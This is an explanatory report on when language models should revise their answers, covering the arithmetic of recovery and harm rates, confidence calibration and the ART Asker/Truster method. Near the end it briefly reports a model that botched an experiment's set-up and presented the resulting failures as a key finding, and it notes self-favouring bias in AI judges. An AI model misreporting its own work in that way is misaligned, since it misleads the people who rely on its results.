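# Ask, refine and trust: when a language model should accept outside feedback on its answers

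## What has to be decided after a model gives its first answer?

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer questions incorrectly. A common remedy is to have the model review its answer, with or without help, and then answer again, which researchers call self-correction or refinement. This fixes some mistakes but introduces others, so a system that relies on it has to decide when to ask for a revision and whether to trust the new answer.

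Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, give an example about a shop's loyalty card that takes $1 off the next purchase for every $20 spent. A customer who spent $80 last time now has a $43 bill, and uses the rewards plus a coupon worth twice as much as the rewards. The model calculated that $80 had earned $4 in rewards, doubled that to get the $8 coupon, subtracted $8 from $43 and answered $35. Each calculation is correct, but the model left out the step of subtracting the $4 in rewards, so the customer should pay $43 − $4 − $8 = $31.

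When the researchers asked for a review, the model repeated its steps and labeled the reasoning correct. A smaller model, which they had trained for this task, instead broke the problem into three questions (how much did the customer get in rewards, what was the coupon worth, how much did the customer pay?) and classified the $35 answer as not addressing all of them. With those questions in its prompt, the larger model listed the rewards and the coupon as separate amounts and reached $31.

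This example involved three decisions: whether $35 deserved a second look, how to make the second attempt (here, through sub-questions), and which of the two answers, $35 or $31, the system should keep when it had no answer key. The last decision is easy to overlook here because the new answer happens to be right. Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues (2023) made it a separate step in *SCREWS*, an earlier framework by the same lead author, whereas most earlier methods had simply kept the latest version. The team pointed out that even infallible feedback can lead to an answer with new errors. They also wrote "revision" rather than "refinement", because "refinement" implies an improvement that may not come.

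Terms vary from paper to paper. In this report, the *draft* is the model's first answer. A *critique* is a judgement on the draft, which may be only that it is wrong or may include where and why. The *revision* is the model's answer after a critique or a bare request to look again. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls revision without a written critique *direct refinement*.

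Critiques also differ in where they come from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model trying to fix its answer using only its own abilities. A plainer name is *self-correction without outside feedback*. *External feedback* comes from outside the model that wrote the draft, such as from a person, another model, a program that runs tests, a search engine or a database. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, make much the same distinction between feedback that a model generates itself and feedback from a human, a tool or another model. Feedback can be external by this definition without adding new information, as with the three loyalty-card questions, which contain no fact that was missing from the problem.

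A *gate* looks at the draft and decides whether to seek a revision. An *acceptance rule* looks at both the draft and the revision and decides which to keep. Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that a gate saves computation when it lets a draft stand, because the system never generates the revision, whereas an acceptance rule always needs both answers. In the set-up that Huang and colleagues used, one round of self-correction takes three calls to the model (draft, critique, new answer), while a plain answer takes one. A gate that sent a third of the drafts on for revision would reduce the average to about 1.7 calls, plus whatever computation the gate itself uses. But an acceptance rule has more information, because the revision already exists, while a gate has to predict from the draft whether a revision would help.

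### Four outcomes and one formula

Researchers measure the effect of revision on sets of questions with known answers, and three such benchmarks come up repeatedly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, written by people, that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. To answer the question in the title, a model has to work out that it should compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer.

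After one round of revision every question falls into one of four groups. A right draft stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong draft becomes right or stays wrong. Here is the count for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, on 3,270 BoolQ questions without outside feedback, from Zhang's study of 29 models:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | 2,762 | 159 |
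| **Draft wrong** | 122 | 227 |

Revision corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159, a net loss of 37 answers, or 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. The *recovery rate* R is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, here 122 out of 349, or 35.0%. The *harm rate* H is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong, here 159 out of 2,921, or 5.4%. Accuracy fell even though R was more than six times H, because there were more than eight times as many right drafts as wrong ones.

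The general formula takes two steps. Let A be the draft accuracy, the share of drafts that are right. Wrong drafts make up 1 − A of the questions, and revision repairs a fraction R of them, which adds (1 − A)R to accuracy. Right drafts make up A of the questions, and revision spoils a fraction H of them, which takes away A·H. For a single round in which the system keeps every revision, then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − A·H**

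This is arithmetic and involves no theory of how models behave. It holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has counted the four outcomes.

Round the Llama figures to R = 35% and H = 5%, and take 2,000 questions. If the drafts are right half the time, revision repairs 350 of the 1,000 wrong ones and spoils 50 of the 1,000 right ones, for a gain of 15 points. If the drafts are right 95% of the time, it repairs 35 of 100 and spoils 95 of 1,900, and accuracy drops by 3 points. R and H are the same in both cases. Setting the formula to zero gives the draft accuracy at which repairs and losses cancel out:

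**break-even A = R / (R + H) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%**

Revising every answer raises accuracy when the drafts' accuracy is below the break-even level and lowers it when their accuracy is above that level. Llama's drafts on BoolQ were already 89.3% accurate, above the break-even level of about 86.5% calculated from the unrounded rates.

A model that is usually right can therefore gain little accuracy by revising every answer, and can lose a good deal. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, rearranges the same identity to show that revision helps only if R, the share of wrong answers it repairs, exceeds H, the share of right answers it spoils, multiplied by A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy of the drafts. The multiplier is 3 when drafts are 75% accurate and 19 when they are 95% accurate. At 95%, even a procedure that repaired every mistake would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than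 one right answer in 19.

The recovery rate may also shrink as models improve, which would make revision harder to justify. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest of three models, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its errors without outside help, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. With DeepSeek's figures, revision raises accuracy only if the harm rate stays below about 1.1%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the mistakes a strong model still makes could plausibly be mostly the hard ones.

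Revision can still help strong models, because A depends on the set of questions as well as the model. The same model can be above break-even on school arithmetic and well below it on research problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports a gain from self-correction on every benchmark it tested when results are pooled across models. Google's Gemini Pro gained only modestly, compared with weaker models, on two collections of hard questions. The paper's explanation is that a later revision has less to fix when a model's drafts are good or when it already corrects itself while reasoning.

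R and H can also change for the same model, depending on the feedback, the prompt or the task. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, to each of 500 arithmetic problems and had it answer again. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

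The effect of changing an answer also depends on the type of question. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it and changing a right one always makes it wrong. On GSM8K, a model can replace one wrong number with another, which uses computation without changing the score, while changing a right number almost certainly makes the answer wrong.

Many papers report only accuracy before and after revision, which doesn't show how many wrong answers the model corrected or how many right answers it spoiled. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich works out that the model could have reached those totals by correcting none of its nine mistakes and spoiling eight right answers, or by correcting all nine and spoiling 17. In the first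 case, the model needs a better way to find its errors, while in the second it mostly needs to be stopped from changing right answers.

To account for a gate, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) multiplies the gain from revision by the share of wrong drafts that the gate sends on, and the loss by the share of right drafts that it sends on. In the case above, where 95% of drafts were right and revision lost 3 points, a gate that sends on 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones would produce a gain of a little under half a point, if R and H stay the same among the drafts it picks. The system would also revise only 23% of its answers instead of all of them. A gate that never sent on a right draft would remove the loss completely. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to leave right answers alone, and GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195. A system in ordinary use has no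 answer key, so its gate has to use a substitute score, typically a measure of the model's confidence.

### Two ways for a confidence score to be good

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers and eighty of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a calibrated score may carry no information about which individual answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, a gate based on that score could only revise all the answers or none.

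*Discrimination* is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones; only the order of the scores matters, not their values. Suppose a model answers half of a hundred questions correctly, and reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. The 90% is far too high as a probability, since none of those answers is correct, but a gate with its threshold at 92% would still catch every error because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

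Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, less useful in deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, even though the scores no longer match how often the model is right. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to prioritize discrimination. They find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

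For a gate, Yona and colleagues have the stronger argument. A gate needs a cut-off that separates good drafts from bad, and anyone with a few hundred marked examples can find one on whatever scale the score uses. If the score ranks drafts badly, no cut-off will separate them well. Calibration matters more when an acceptance rule has to compare confidence from two different sources. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, and an outside adviser reports 80% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time. A rule that keeps the answer with the higher confidence will choose the model's answer every time the two disagree, so the adviser's answers will have no effect.

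## Why not let the model judge its own answer?

Researchers tried self-correction without outside feedback early on because it needs no second model, tool or training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a simple loop that later papers often tested or disputed. One model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the draft using that feedback. Each step has its own prompt with a few worked examples. The loop repeats, with earlier versions and comments kept in the prompt, until the feedback indicates that the work is good enough or the loop has run four times. The system returns the last version, so it has no acceptance rule.

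The researchers wrote the example feedback to be specific and actionable, meaning it points to particular words in the draft and proposes a change. In one case, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the program could use the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, which the rewritten program does. Vaguer feedback helped less. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a passage to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

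Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, most of the gains were large. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. When the task was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, the score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, judges preferred the refined reply to the draft 74.6% of the time. The paper reports this as a gain of 49.2 points over the draft's 25.4%. That is generous, because both figures come from the same head-to-head comparisons. Two equally good replies would each have been preferred half the time, so the refined replies did about 25 points better than even.

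School mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged everything to be good on 94% of the problems, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. Since it objected to only 6% of its answers, it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

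### What the answer key was doing

Other early methods had reported much bigger gains on reasoning, including about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule. After each attempt the loop looked up the answer key, and it stopped as soon as the answer was right, so it could never spoil a right draft. They ran the same kind of loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds:

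| Accuracy (%) | Draft | Answer key stops the loop | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, GSM8K** | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| **GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA** | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| **GPT-4, GSM8K** | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| **GPT-4, CommonSenseQA** | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing shows how much the answer key contributes. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose that whenever the draft answer doesn't match the key, the system picks one of the other four at random, and if that is also wrong, it picks one of the remaining three. With two guesses among four options, it would correct half of the wrong drafts on average. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to what it achieved by reviewing its work, and GPT-4's from 82% to 91%, higher than it achieved by reviewing.

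Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA in the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it toward another option. More generally, they suggest that if the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can do with it. Asking for a review adds no information about the question, but it changes the prompt, which can lead the model away from a right answer.

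The wording of the prompt made a difference. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2, an older Meta model, dropped from 62% to 43.5% when prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when prompted to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point with the verification prompt, or one question out of 200. But none of the three wordings improved either model's score, and losses as small as GPT-4-Turbo's are hard to tell from noise.

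### Revision against voting

Self-correction may be a poor use of computation even when it raises accuracy. Two rounds take five calls to the model, which could instead be used for *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the system keeps the most common answer. This works when wrong answers differ from each other while right ones match, and it doesn't require the model to judge anything.

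Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after one round, which takes six responses, and did not improve with a second round, which brings the total to nine responses and scored 83.0%. Voting reached 85.3% with six independent responses and 88.2% with nine. If the researchers had compared debate only with a single answer, they could have credited the exchange of criticism with an improvement that voting achieves with less computation.

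Prompts can distort the comparison too. In *Self-Refine*, the prompt for writing a sentence from 20 to 30 given words did not clearly require the sentence to use all of them. That requirement became clear only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues added it to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words before any revision, more than the 67.0% that *Self-Refine* had reported after revision. Running the feedback loop on these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

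Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it mostly doesn't work for essays. It also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and taking more samples then only makes that answer look more certain. A critique could in principle correct the answer if the critic can see the mistake.

### Finding a mistake and fixing one

A model that fails to correct itself may not have noticed its mistake, or may have noticed it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, arithmetic with several steps, and closing nested brackets in the right order. For four of the puzzles, at least three people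 marked the first wrong step in each solution. A program did most of the marking for the brackets. In one solution, the model is sorting "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", and it drops "hypochlorite" when it merges two partial lists at the fourth step.

The annotators had no special expertise and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The models did much worse. Five of them were asked to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo never got above 15%. Asking for a verdict on every step caught more mistakes than asking once about the whole solution, but it also raised more false alarms on solutions without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra verdict is another chance to object. A system that revised whatever such a critic objected to would fix more wrong drafts, but it would also introduce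 errors into more correct ones.

To test fixing, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own solution. The procedure keeps all the steps before that point, generates the faulty step again with more randomness until it comes out different (eight tries at most), and then lets the model finish from there. If the annotators found no mistake, the solution stays as it is. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with locations picked at random. In percentages of the wrong and right drafts, the results were:

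| | Wrong drafts repaired, true location | Wrong drafts repaired, random location | Right drafts spoiled, true location | Right drafts spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word sorting** | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| **Tracking objects** | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| **Logical deduction** | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| **Arithmetic** | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| **Brackets** | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

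Knowing the location of the mistake multiplied the number of repairs by 1.7 to 3.5. A random location gives the model the same chance to try again, so the difference must come from knowing where the mistake is. This is the best evidence here that outside help with finding mistakes is worth having, even when the helper can't give the right answer.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, however. Even with the mistake pointed out, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong drafts unrepaired on every task, and more than four-fifths on two of them. The procedure is admittedly crude, since it gives the model no explanation of what is wrong with the step. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because some drafts reach the right answer despite a mistake, and redoing the faulty step can lead to a wrong one. Most tasks had only 45 right drafts, so a single draft changes the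 figures for this harm by about 2 percentage points.

Even with perfect information about where the errors are, revision can lower accuracy when the drafts are already highly accurate. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates in the table for tracking objects, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87%.

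In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain where a mistake is, so the researchers simulated critics that locate it correctly only some of the time. They estimate that such a critic has to be right 60% to 70% of the time to be useful. They then trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, using four kinds of puzzle for training and the fifth for testing. It beat the much larger PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained to find mistakes, on four of the five puzzles, for example by 37.7% to 18.0% on tracking objects. But none of its scores came near 60%, and GPT-4 did better without any training on the task.

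### Do newer models do better?

Those experiments used models from 2023. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves along the way, so they might also be better at reviewing a finished answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including mathematics and essays in law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the problem's checklist of about ten yes/no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models had five turns, including the first answer.

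Without feedback, the models' scores hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. When the researchers told the models which criteria they had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%, GPT-5 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 98.4%. Small models gained less from the same feedback, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1%. When the feedback covered half of the criteria, models fixed what it mentioned and mostly left the rest unchanged.

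This result resembles the finding about locations, on harder problems and with better models, but the feedback here reveals more than a location. It consists of unmet items from the same checklist used to grade the answer. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may name a point that the answer has to make. Part of the gain is therefore like the gain from telling GPT-3.5 to use all the words. The same applies to a variant in which Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed, and reached 75.8%. It found many of its own failures once it knew what to look for, so what it had lacked was in large part a standard to check against.

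Lee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 often stops to check itself and try other approaches while working on its first answer. On later turns, its reasoning is about 70% shorter, and it mostly confirms that the existing solution is consistent. A model like this may do much of its useful self-correction before it gives its first answer.

Results also differ by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points with no feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, whereas models' scores in science and mathematics changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* proposes an explanation for such differences, that a second look helps most when the answer is easy to check. Its clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such a combination can be very hard,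 but checking one only requires substituting the values. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Averaged over five models, the second look removed about two-thirds of the errors.

Claude Haiku corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong SAT answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones. The prompts may account for some of this contrast, because the BBEH procedure included a written critique and the SAT procedure didn't. But the average gain from self-correction also varied by puzzle type within BBEH, where the procedure was constant. Two other models rated each type of puzzle for how easily an answer can be verified, and their ratings correlated with the gain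 (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). How much reasoning a puzzle needs also correlated with the gain, at 0.54.

These results show that models can sometimes correct themselves. They are weaker evidence for relying on self-correction, since the study didn't compare it with voting. Some of the tasks where a model judges itself best are also those where it least needs to, such as SAT, where a few lines of code can check an answer without error.

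### Self-critique combined with voting

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares voting alone with revision followed by voting, and the combination scored higher. The model samples eight solutions, reworks, critiques and corrects each one over four rounds, and then takes a vote over the eight final answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a plain vote over eight solutions. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 79.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 and from 39.5% to 47.2% on the harder OlympiadBench.

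The comparison gives both methods eight solutions but not the same amount of computation. A plain vote takes eight calls to the model, while the refinement method takes 104, with eight for the first solutions and 96 for the rework (eight solutions, four rounds, three calls each). Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they give a reason to doubt that a vote among 104 solutions would have caught up. Extra samples tend to repeat the same reasoning. On one set of competition problems, two samples contained about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning on average, and 32 samples only about 2.5. The argument is plausible, but they didn't run the larger vote that would settle it.

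They also removed only the critique, so the model still reworked each solution four times. Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 55.6% on MATH500, so the critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over plain voting. For the 7B model, it accounts for 1.2 of 2.6 points. On OlympiadBench and on AMC, another set of competition problems, it accounts for at most a third of the gain. The critique therefore helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from working through the problem again. Single corrections were unreliable, and for some models and rounds they did more harm than good before the vote filtered them.

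An example in the paper shows that a critique can help without being right. One of eight solutions to a problem about an angle already has the correct answer, 28°. In the second round, the critique disputes the solution and proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The model doesn't use the equation. It starts its derivation over and gets 28° again. The critique prompted a fresh attempt, but following its equation would have led to a wrong answer.

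### What current models still miss

The strongest models of late 2026 make the same kind of mistake on longer tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real assignments from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. For one assignment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Every calculation in such a report could be correct, so the model would have had to check its own set-up to catch the mistake.

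In a follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models that act as judges can also be biased toward their own work, and greater ability may not remove this bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased. Such a bias matters most for an acceptance rule, because a model that has to choose between its own draft and a better answer from someone else will tend to keep the draft.

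Models can therefore correct themselves in some cases. Huang and colleagues limited their claim that models cannot self-correct to reasoning, and noted that models are much better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than whether an argument is sound. But when checking an answer takes about as much knowledge or skill as producing it, a model that relies on its own judgement will miss many of its mistakes, and asking it to look again is an unreliable way to raise accuracy. None of these experiments trained the answering model to revise, and such training could change the results.

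If models mostly fail at noticing mistakes, but can fix a fair share of them once someone points them out, then a helper only has to be better than the model at telling which drafts are wrong. It doesn't have to be able to solve the problem itself, and a much smaller model might be good enough with the right training.

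## How does Ask, Refine, and Trust work, and what did it achieve?

Ask, Refine, and Trust (ART) applies this idea by adding two small models to a large one. The *Asker* is the gate and decides whether the large model should revise its draft. The *Truster* is the acceptance rule and chooses between the draft and the revision. The large model writes both answers and gets no extra training. Shridhar and colleagues released the method in November 2023 and presented it at NAACL, a language processing conference, in 2024.

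ART grew out of SCREWS, which had the same three steps but used one model, with different prompts, for all of them. Shridhar and colleagues reported in SCREWS that 71.6% of ChatGPT's step-by-step solutions on GSM8K were right. Accuracy rose to 73.0% when ChatGPT revised them by the same method and to 73.7% when it revised by splitting the problem into sub-questions. Choosing between answers was the weak point. When ChatGPT solved every problem both ways, the two methods were about equally accurate but often failed on different problems, so picking the right answer whenever either method found it would have given 85.4%. With ChatGPT choosing, accuracy was 74.9%. It did sometimes choose well, as in a problem about three people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, where the draft gave the right average of 80, the revision changed it to 85, and the selection step went back to 80. The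 team guessed that models trained specifically for selection would do better than prompted ones, which ART tests.

### Training the Asker

The Asker starts as a general-purpose Llama 2 model from Meta. The researchers tried versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (7B, 13B and 70B). They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on worked solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Then they had LLaMA 70B answer each problem five times, with different amounts of randomness to vary the answers. They labeled each answer "Yes" (revise) if its final number was wrong and "No" if it was right. That makes 37,365 answers, and the Asker trained on about 35,000.

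GSM8K also comes with sub-questions that match the steps of a correct solution. The researchers put these before the label in each training example. Because a language model writes from left to right, the trained Asker writes its own sub-questions before it gives a verdict, and the verdict can depend on them. The Asker is meant to check the draft against each question and call for a revision if any is left unanswered.

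But the labels come only from the final answers. Nobody marked whether a draft had addressed the sub-questions, so a draft that addresses them all but gets one multiplication wrong has the same "Yes" label as one that skips a step. The Asker therefore learns to predict whether the final answer is right, with the sub-questions as intermediate steps. Its statement that some questions remain unanswered may not describe the actual mistake.

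### The second attempt

When the Asker calls for a revision, the large model receives the problem and the sub-questions, then answers again. The formula for this step is y_ref = ψ(x; subq), where ψ is the large model, x the problem, subq the sub-questions and y_ref the revision. It includes neither the draft nor any comment on what was wrong with it. If the formula is complete, the revision is a new attempt by a different method rather than a correction of the draft. SCREWS gives some reason to expect this to help. The accuracy of ChatGPT's solutions through sub-questions fell from 71.9% to 71.3% when it revised them by the same method, but rose to 74.0% when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead.

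The loyalty-card problem goes through every stage. The draft answer is $35. It labels the $8 discount "rewards" and gives no separate figure for the coupon. The Asker writes its three questions and finds that the draft doesn't answer all of them. Given these questions, the large model subtracts both the rewards and the coupon and gets the correct answer, $31. The Truster then ranks the $31 solution above the $35 one.

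In a second problem, a phone at 60% charge gains one percentage point every three minutes, and the draft answer for the time to full charge is 40 × 3 = 120 minutes, or two hours. The Asker writes three questions and finds an answer to each in the draft, so the system returns the draft without refining it.

### How the Truster learns to choose

The obvious training data for the Truster would be drafts paired with their revisions. In 80% of cases, however, the draft and the revision had the same final answer, so most pairs would have taught it nothing about correctness. The researchers went back to the five sampled answers per problem and paired right answers with wrong ones to the same problem, which gave 15,000 training examples for GSM8K. They then trained a 13B Llama model to give the right answer the higher score, using this loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

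**L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_j) − r_θ(x, y_k) ) ]**

Here x is the problem, y_j is the right answer and y_k is the wrong one. The Truster, r_θ, takes a problem and one answer and returns a score. Training adjusts its parameters, θ. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over all pairs in the training data.

If the Truster gives both answers the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the right answer scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the Truster ranks in the wrong order therefore affect its training the most. After training, the system keeps whichever answer scores higher.

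The Truster's loss depends only on the difference between its scores for two answers to the same problem. It therefore learns to compare answers to one problem, and a single score can't be read as the probability that an answer is right. The scores are enough to choose between a draft and a revision, but not to warn a user that both are probably wrong. The Truster is also trained on pairs of drafts, while in use it compares a draft with a revision organized around sub-questions, which is a somewhat different kind of text.

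### Results on school mathematics

The test used GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. For LLaMA 70B and ChatGPT, the researchers also had the large model do everything itself: decide whether to revise, revise with sub-questions, and choose between the answers. Accuracy in percent was:

| | Draft | Own revision | Own revision and own choice | Revision with 13B Asker | 13B Asker and Truster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
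| **LLaMA 70B** | 59.74 | 59.83 | 60.43 | 62.74 | 63.85 |
| **ChatGPT** | 77.71 | 78.46 | 78.89 | 82.18 | 82.64 |
| **GPT-4** | 91.88 | not run | not run | 93.72 | 94.08 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain over self-refinement as 5 points. Comparing the last column with the large model's own revision and choice gives a gain of 3.4 points for LLaMA 70B, just under 3.8 for both its chat version and ChatGPT, and 7.0 for a ChatGPT variant called Instruct. The 5-point figure is within this range but higher than the gain for most of the models. Shridhar and colleagues also mention a gain of about 7 points over Self-Refine, from 75.10 to 82.64. The 75.10 comes from Huang and colleagues, whose drafts were 75.9% accurate, so almost 2 points of that gap existed before any revision.

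The GPT-4 baselines come from earlier papers, and both scored 93.10%. Self-Refine reached that score by revising drafts that were 92.9% accurate. The SCREWS result involved no revision. GPT-4 solved each problem twice, independently, and then chose between the two solutions, one of which used sub-questions that another model had written with access to the correct solution. ART's lead of about one percentage point over these baselines amounts to 13 problems.

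Most of the improvement comes from revision with the 13B Asker, which accounts for 3.00 of the 4.11 points gained with LLaMA 70B, 4.47 of 4.93 with ChatGPT and 1.84 of 2.20 with GPT-4. The Truster then added a net 15 or so correct answers for LLaMA, six for ChatGPT and five for GPT-4. The last two gains could be due to chance.

The Truster had little room to improve accuracy. LLaMA 70B revised 36% of its drafts with the 13B Asker. If four-fifths of those revisions repeated the draft's answer, as in the researchers' count, the Truster would have had two different answers to choose between on only about 95 of the 1,319 problems. Revision had already produced a net gain of 40 right answers on those problems, so it could have spoiled at most about 27 right drafts. The Truster added 1.1 points, and even a perfect one could have added only about 2.

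The Asker affects both which drafts the large model revises and which sub-questions it sees while revising. The choice of drafts seems to matter more. When LLaMA 70B and ChatGPT had sub-questions but chose which drafts to revise themselves, they gained only 0.09 and 0.75 points over their drafts. When the 7B Asker chose the drafts, ChatGPT reached 80.89% in a revision that the results list as having no sub-questions. When the researchers varied the share of drafts revised, both models were most accurate at about 30% to 35%, and revising every draft made them less accurate than leaving the drafts unchanged.

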